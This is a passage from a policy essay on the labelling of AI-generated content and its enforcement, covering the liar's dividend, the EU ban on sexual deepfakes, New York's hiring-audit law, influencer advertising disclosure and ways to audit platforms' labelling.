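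The liar's dividend may depend less on AI than its name suggests. In one experiment, politicians who called a story about them misinformation gained more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it. In the only experiment that tested one, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the benefit, though the benefit was small to begin with.

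A signed record of when and how a camera captured a video could help journalists make such a correction, though Schiff and colleagues did not test this. A signed record could not help with written reports, where they found the largest dividend, and their results suggest it would add little to video that people already believe. It would be more valuable if people have become less willing to believe video since 2022, as AI video has become more realistic and more common. It might also help with audio, which the experiments did not cover.

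Provenance would not help in every case. Someone who secretly films a politician may have a phone that doesn't sign its recordings, or may remove the provenance record for fear that it will identify them. Supporters who rally to a politician out of loyalty may not care about a signature. Provenance would make signed recordings harder to deny, but as they become common, liars could point to a missing signature to dismiss unsigned recordings, including many made by witnesses and whistleblowers.

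Incorrect AI labels can add to the liar's dividend. A politician who wants to dismiss a real photograph has a much better excuse if a platform or well-known detector has marked it as AI-made.

### A ban instead of a label

EU lawmakers decided that disclosure was not enough for sexual deepfakes. The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added to the AI Act a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and those that generate child sexual abuse material. The regulation's recitals describe non-consensual intimate material as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". On this view, making the material is itself the wrong, and telling viewers that it is synthetic doesn't undo it.

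Much of the political pressure came from the Grok scandal. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that the European Parliament made the ban on nudification apps a condition of agreeing to the wider law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the same law shortened the grace period for marking AI content. Lawmakers therefore still supported transparency for other content.

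*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, under which a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. For most companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark AI content.

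This approach puts the duty on the company that supplies the tool, which can refuse a request before any picture exists. It avoids part of the selection problem because it doesn't rely on abusers to declare what they have made. On X, everyone knew that the Grok account was a chatbot, but that did not prevent the surge in images. On 8 January, X limited image requests to paying users, and it later barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10% by mid-January. This suggests that such restrictions can work quickly, although public anger and official investigations may also have contributed to the fall.

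But abusers can also switch tools under a ban. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than its account on X. Months later, Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women despite the company's promises, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Software that people run on their own computers is even harder for a regulator to control.

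The ban also has gaps. It excludes realistic pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it probably wouldn't cover many of the bikini images that caused the scandal. Its rule for users applies only to deployers, a term that excludes people acting privately, though they may still be breaking criminal law.

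## What enforcement adds

A labelling rule gives creators and companies a reason to comply only if they expect to lose something by breaking it. Somebody has to notice that a label is missing, prove who should have added it and penalize them. Others have to hear about the penalty, because they decide whether to label based on the risk they think they face.

In the disclosure condition q(F + R) ≥ L, the chance q that silence proves costly is therefore a product:

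q = chance of finding the missing label × chance of proving a breach × chance that the authority then acts

If these chances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, q is 0.05, the value assumed earlier. With L at 100 and F + R at 1,000, doubling any one of the three chances would make labelling and not labelling cost the same. But if an authority can almost never prove a breach, so that the second chance is only 0.01, q falls to 0.001 and F + R would have to reach 100,000 to make the costs equal.

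### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how enforcement can fail at each of these steps. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races, but the law sets no standard the tool must meet.

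*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from only 13. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how their managers use it. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach or a legitimate exemption.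 The paper calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit report but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. US regulators often see a warning sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below that level, although auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fell below it. Some auditors also described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so an employer with a bad audit may lose less money by not publishing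 it, even if the city notices.

The city was unlikely to notice violations because it relied on complaints, and candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer never gave them the required notice that it was being used. Complaining was also difficult. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

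The law still changed some employers' behavior. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the rules, and one company in the *Null Compliance* survey had stopped using them only for jobs in New York. But published audits remained rare, and Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 audit reports by November 2024. The department has since agreed to most of the state auditors' recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement from the department's new commissioner, larger staff and new data division.

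### Exemptions for AI content

An unlabelled post on social media is at least as ambiguous as a missing hiring audit. The EU's deepfake rule doesn't apply if the picture is real, if AI made only a standard edit, if the person who posted it was acting privately, or if viewers are unlikely to mistake it for reality. A stranger can rarely rule out all four. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their September 2026 audit that most deepfakes on risky subjects were unlabelled, but they state that the audit did not set out to assess legal compliance.

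Even a visible mark can be disputed. In that audit, 31 of the 141 posts produced by AI or 3D software had some disclosure in the picture itself, such as a logo or a line of text. In 14 of the 31, that disclosure was only a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner. An authority would have to decide whether an ordinary viewer would understand that sign as a clear notice of AI use.

Providers are much easier to test. An inspector can generate a picture with a company's tool and examine the file before any editor or platform can alter it. If the file contains no mark, the provider is clearly responsible. Now that the grace period for older systems has ended, an authority could repeat the researchers' test of ten tools, in which Luma's files seemed to have no mark. The authority would need the company's own detector to rule out a private watermark. Once the picture is on a platform, a missing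 mark is much weaker evidence against the provider, since somebody else may have removed it.

Lawmakers could also make exemptions easier to check by requiring companies to claim them openly. For example, a publisher that claims an exemption for editorial review might have to record who reviewed each AI-written article and when. Keeping these records would take some work, but an inspector could then compare the claim with the editor's files.

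### Undisclosed advertising by influencers

Advertising on social media is a closer parallel to AI labelling than hiring is. An individual creator decides whether to add a short notice, which may put followers off. Outsiders often can't tell whether a post needs one because they don't know whether a brand paid for it.

EU consumer law already requires influencers to disclose advertising. In February 2024, the European Commission and consumer authorities from 22 member states, Norway and Iceland reported that, of the 576 influencers they checked, 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it as advertising. They also found that 38% did not use the platforms' built-in labels when they should have. The authorities did not claim that the sample was representative, and an influencer who disclosed most but not all advertisements would fail the "systematic" test. Even so,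 years of binding rules had not made disclosure routine. The authorities selected 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

Stricter disclosure rules can increase hidden advertising. In *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media*, Daniel Ershov and Matthew Mitchell compared Instagram influencers in Germany, where the rules became stricter from late 2016, with influencers in Spain, where they did not. They looked for undisclosed advertisements by analysing the wording of posts, which can't prove that a brand paid for any particular post. Sponsored content increased in Germany relative to Spain, including posts that looked like advertisements but had no disclosure.

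One possible explanation is that followers who expect advertisements to be labelled take an unlabelled post for a sincere recommendation, which makes an undisclosed advertisement more valuable. This would be the advertising equivalent of implied authenticity. If AI labels work the same way, a labelling law could make unlabelled forgeries more convincing when most honest creators comply but others are rarely caught.

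Britain's experience is more encouraging. In 2021, the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, reported that influencers had clearly labelled only 35% of the advertisements it found in a sample of Instagram Stories. It began naming repeat offenders on its website and later bought advertisements on Instagram to warn their followers. In a later check of Instagram and TikTok, the share was 57%. The two checks covered different posts and used different methods, so the increase may partly reflect those differences, and naming offenders was only one of several changes. But the authority did show other influencers the consequences of breaking the rule, which a confidential warning would not have done.

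### Powers and cases under AI labelling laws

By early December 2026, authorities had announced many more powers over AI labels than cases.

| Jurisdiction | Main sanction | Publicly known action on labels |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No widely reported fine |
| China | Penalties under other internet laws | Action against accounts and removal of posts |
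| India | Loss of a platform's legal protection for users' posts | No widely reported case |
| South Korea | Fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Fines suspended for at least the first year |
| California | $5,000 per violation per day in the Act as first passed | No widely reported case |

Authorities may have acted despite the lack of reported cases, since they often begin with private letters or warnings. Most of the laws were also very new. In the EU, the marking duty had covered older systems for only a few days.

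National authorities will enforce much of the EU's AI law, and Poland's is one of those already operating. Poland 24's *Poland's new AI enforcement powers take effect* (2026) reports that on 28 October the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) gained powers to inspect companies and impose fines. The AI law in Poland's official register sets that date. KRiBSI's electronic complaints form was not ready that day, though a notice on its website announces the launch of online services. A company that reports its own mistake or cooperates can receive a lighter sanction, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026).

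凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, calls the Polish body the first national AI enforcement agency in the EU to be fully set up. Spain created a specialised AI agency earlier, so that claim depends on what counts as fully set up. The report also notes that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished, which lets companies argue that a weak mark is good enough.

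Labels do not seem to be Poland's first priority. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that in September Pamela Krzypkowska, then the candidate to lead the regulator, announced that the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs. By the end of the month, she was head of the regulator and complaints about AI were arriving, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). A new regulator can reasonably start with the most serious harms, but companies may conclude that a missing label carries little immediate risk.

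China's internet regulator has announced the most enforcement action. Its labelling measures contain no fines and refer officials to other laws. In February 2026, the regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed more than 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Chinese creators therefore face a real risk of enforcement, but its size is unknown because the regulator did not estimate how much unlabelled content remained. The totals also don't show whether officials targeted the most deceptive posts, because officials choose which content to pursue and China censors political speech.

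In India, a platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its protection from liability for what users post, but this matters only if somebody then sues or prosecutes the platform over that content. South Korea's government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year of its law, so companies there have had time to prepare but little reason to fear penalties. In California, public prosecutors could bring cases from August, but the legislature rewrote the law less than two months later.

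### What outsiders can see

Researchers and journalists could find many missing labels for the authorities if they had the data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data, and platforms offer special interfaces for this. But these interfaces severely restrict the information about each post and leave out AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts for their audit through ordinary accounts and extract the labels from each platform's web pages or underlying data.

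The EU's public database of moderation decisions does not fill the gap. It has a category for synthetic media, but of the four platforms in the audit, only Instagram and X seem to use it, and only Instagram's entries were detailed enough to analyse. About 9% of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those, Instagram had removed or demoted the content. Instagram may label AI content more often than this suggests, because the law requires platforms to explain decisions that restrict a post, and a platform might not regard a label as a restriction.

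Outsiders can sometimes observe other measures directly. Two to four weeks after collecting the posts, the researchers found that four of the 75 deepfakes were gone, one from Instagram and three from TikTok. They could not tell whether the platforms or the creators had deleted them.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The same law could support a demand for label data, which platforms could supply with little effort because they already store it.

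### Test uploads, published rates and independent audits

Random test uploads, like those in the September 2026 audit, are the simplest way for an authority to check a platform, because nobody can dispute that the content is synthetic. Using the earlier calculation for deepfakes, an authority would need about 366 files per platform to estimate a labelling rate of about 61% to within five percentage points, if each file were an independent test. It would need more in practice, because files from the same tool tend to be labelled or missed together. This is still much less work than searching thousands of posts for deepfakes. But test uploads provide no information about creators who remove marks, and a platform that recognises the test accounts could treat them differently.

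If platforms had to publish their coverage rates, those rates would draw on far more data, since a platform can count every label it displays. But it can't count the AI content it failed to recognise. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 AI-made posts, recognises 500 of them and labels 475. It could report coverage of 95%, when the true figure is 47.5%. A platform with a worse detector could report a better rate, because it would leave the hardest cases out of the total. Published rates would therefore need an outside estimate of the AI content that the platform missed.

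An independent auditor with access to the platform's systems could make that estimate. The audit's value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

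New York's hiring law lets employers choose and pay their auditors. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it also does not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Audits of AI labels would need common rules on these points, or each platform could pick the method that gave it the best score.

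Test uploads seem the best place to start because an authority can begin them without a platform's cooperation. Published rates and independent audits could follow once the law requires platforms to provide the data. Even with all three methods, authorities would need an ordinary investigation to identify the person behind a particular unlabelled forgery.

### The case against heavy enforcement

Critics argue that strict enforcement will lead people to label too much. Suppose a photographer thinks there is a 20% chance that an edit needs a label, and labelling it would mean a loss of 30 from a smaller audience. If q is 0.05 and F + R is 1,000, the expected loss from leaving the label off is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10, so the photographer doesn't label the picture. If the authority raises F + R to 5,000, the expected loss rises to 50, and the photographer adds a label that is probably unnecessary.

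After a trade association sued several German influencers for mentioning brands without an advertising label, some influencers began to label almost everything as advertising, even recommendations nobody had paid for. In September 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that merely tagging a company in a picture does not always require a label. By then, followers of the most cautious influencers could hardly tell from the label which posts were paid for.

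Over-labelling is a strong argument against high penalties for borderline cases, but not against enforcement in general. An authority can reserve fines for clear breaches, such as a generator that does not mark its output, and publish examples of edits that need no label. It can also count false labels as errors when it assesses a platform.

Another objection is that enforcement will fall hardest on small businesses and individual creators, who can't afford lawyers. The EU's rules partly address this by capping fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two limits, not the higher, as Jarovsky explains. A design studio with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks €30 million. Even €60,000 could ruin the studio, and answering an investigation is a burden even if no fine follows. Regulators would spare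 most small creators by concentrating on the providers of popular tools and the largest platforms, where one correction can affect millions of posts.

When most people break a rule, officials can also choose whom to punish. A government could ignore unlabelled videos from its supporters and pursue those from its critics. Choosing cases at random, publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to a court would make this harder, but these safeguards offer little protection where courts are not independent.

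In the United States, the main legal objection is that a compulsory label forces people to speak. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged a California law on deceptive election content. The law allowed parody if it carried a label in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of the law, noting that the required label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video. The court struck the law down in 2025.

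Some AI labels could still be constitutional after the ruling. Since 1985, the US Supreme Court has allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial advertising, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. A short notice on a shoe advertisement is therefore easier to defend than a large one on political satire. Hidden marks interfere less with the speaker's message, but they can raise privacy concerns if they reveal who made the content. The EU's lighter disclosure rule for art and satire also reduces the conflict with free speech.
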